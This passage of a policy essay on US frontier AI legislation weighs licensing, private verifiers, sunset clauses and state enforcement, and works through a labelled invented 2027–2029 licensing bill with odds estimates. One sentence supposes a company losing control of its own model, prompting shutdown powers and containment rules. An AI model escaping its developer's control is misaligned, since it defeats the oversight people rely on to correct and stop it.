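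A smaller public stake is more plausible. According to Newsday, both Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman have shown interest in giving the public some stake in AI, and Trump's administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits but not control of frontier AI.

### How design changes the politics

A high threshold leaves fewer people with a reason to fight a law. It also weakens the opponents' case, because a startup founder is a more sympathetic witness at a hearing than a trillion-dollar company's lawyer, and the FRONTIER Act's spending tests would give most founders no reason to object. The thresholds need to count spending as well as compute, because a company can reduce its compute by improving its methods but would find it harder to hide a billion dollars of spending.

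Independent evaluators would help a law last, because voters trust them more than they trust officials, and firms that earn money from audits would lobby to keep the requirement. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no market for independent private assurance exists yet, and proposes that the government do the work first and hand it over gradually. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers from the beginning. Very large developers would pay them, which would tempt verifiers to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned about the problem.

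Sponsors also have to choose between a statute and an executive order. An order is quicker, and can show that a test or report is practical before Congress votes on it. But it gives companies less reason to invest in compliance, because the next president may revoke it. An order can also leave companies without rights that a statute would give them, such as the court hearing in the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders.

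A sunset clause can help or destroy a law, depending on what expires. The assault weapons ban put the time limit on the restriction itself, whereas the Great American AI Act would have put it on the preemption of state rules on AI development. States would have regained their power to make those rules after three years unless Congress acted, so AI companies would have been the ones who needed new votes. Supporters of a control can get most of the benefits of a sunset from a scheduled review, which lets officials correct mistakes while the law stays in force.

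Preserving state law is the best protection against a president who won't enforce a federal one. States could keep their own rules, as safety groups want, or enforce the federal rules themselves. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue developers for breaking its disclosure and verification rules. The TikTok law lacked a clause like this, so Trump could suspend it on his own. States could not enforce emergency orders, which would still depend on the federal government.

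### A licensing bill from 2027 to 2029

Licensing has lost political support since 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the political winds have "shifted dramatically." The following example is invented, but it starts from the seats each party won in the November 2026 elections.

In February 2027, House Democrats introduce a bill that requires the Commerce Department's permission to release any model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee both claim jurisdiction, and hearings last until June. Moderates worry about delays, so the sponsors accept an amendment that grants a licence automatically if the department doesn't decide within 90 days. The bill passes in July by 225 votes to 207, with 34 Democrats and every Republican still voting against it.

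In the Senate, 50 of the 56 Democrats support the bill, along with one Republican. That makes 51 votes, nine short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The sponsors offer to preempt state laws on frontier AI. Seven more Republicans then support the bill, but four Democrats withdraw their support because they won't give up their states' laws, so the total rises only to 54. The bill would most likely fail at this point.

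Suppose instead that a serious accident in early 2028 brings the total to 62 senators, and the House accepts the Senate's changes. Trump vetoes the bill, calling it a gift to China. An override needs 67 senators, so the sponsors are five short. In the House, 250 members vote to override, 40 short of the 290 needed. Republican voters also learn from the veto which side their party is on, and their support for licensing falls before the November election.

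The chance of success by this route is the product of the chances at each stage. If the bill has a 60 percent chance in the House, then a 15 percent chance in the Senate, and then a 20 percent chance of a signature or an override, the result is

$$0.60 \times 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.018$$

or about 2 percent. All three figures are judgements. Doubling the Senate figure would still leave the total below 4 percent.

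The bill expires with the old Congress on January 3, 2029, and a new president takes office 17 days later. A Republican successor would probably keep some form of voluntary testing. A Democratic successor might sign a licensing law, but with 54 Senate seats, Democrats would need six Republican votes or a change to the filibuster to pass it. If the law passed that summer, the department would have to write rules and hire experts while developers sued, arguing that the law is a prior restraint, and it would issue the first licences in 2031.

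If a president who opposes licensing wins in 2032, the law will have had less than two years to gain defenders. Even if opponents lack the 60 Senate votes for repeal, the new commerce secretary can make the law ineffective by leaving every application unanswered, because the amendment that won over the moderates in 2027 grants a licence automatically after 90 days. Treating silence as a refusal would prevent this, but it would let a hostile official block every new model, which is what developers fear.

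### The strongest case against this ranking

The events of June 2026 are evidence against the ranking's assumption that politicians will find mild controls easier to adopt than strict ones. The federal government had no disclosure law for frontier AI when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were using. Frightened officials may skip the mild steps, and a president can sometimes find the power to impose strict ones in an old law. If models keep becoming more dangerous, the government could impose strict controls by emergency order in the next few years, with Congress writing the rules afterwards.

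A disaster could also reorder the list within weeks, and the new order would depend on the type of disaster. If terrorists used an open-weight model to make a weapon, limits on releasing weights might pass without licensing becoming any more likely. If a company lost control of its own model, Congress would be more likely to turn to shutdown powers or a pause. The July attack on Hugging Face had a small effect of this kind. It prompted the Kill Switch Act, and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, then wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

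Mass job losses would push politics in another direction. Safety tests and incident reports don't protect anyone's job, so they would be unlikely to satisfy voters who had lost theirs. Those voters might want the dividend from Sanders's fund, or a halt to the technology that replaced them. They would also form a large bloc that votes on AI before anything else, which supporters of AI safety have lacked so far. Public ownership and a moratorium, at the bottom of the table, could then rank above testing and liability.

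The precedents may also mislead. Cars, medicines and guns changed slowly enough for Congress to correct its mistakes over decades. A law on frontier AI that takes three years to pass and two more to take effect may regulate models nobody uses any more. In that case, a short moratorium at the right moment could matter more than a disclosure law that lasted fifty years.

These objections apply most strongly to the estimates for strict controls, which assume no great shock before 2029. They apply less to the ranking of which controls would last in calmer times. Even after a disaster, Congress would have to choose between a rule that affects a few companies and one that affects every user, and support for a rule that affects every user would start to fall as the fear faded.
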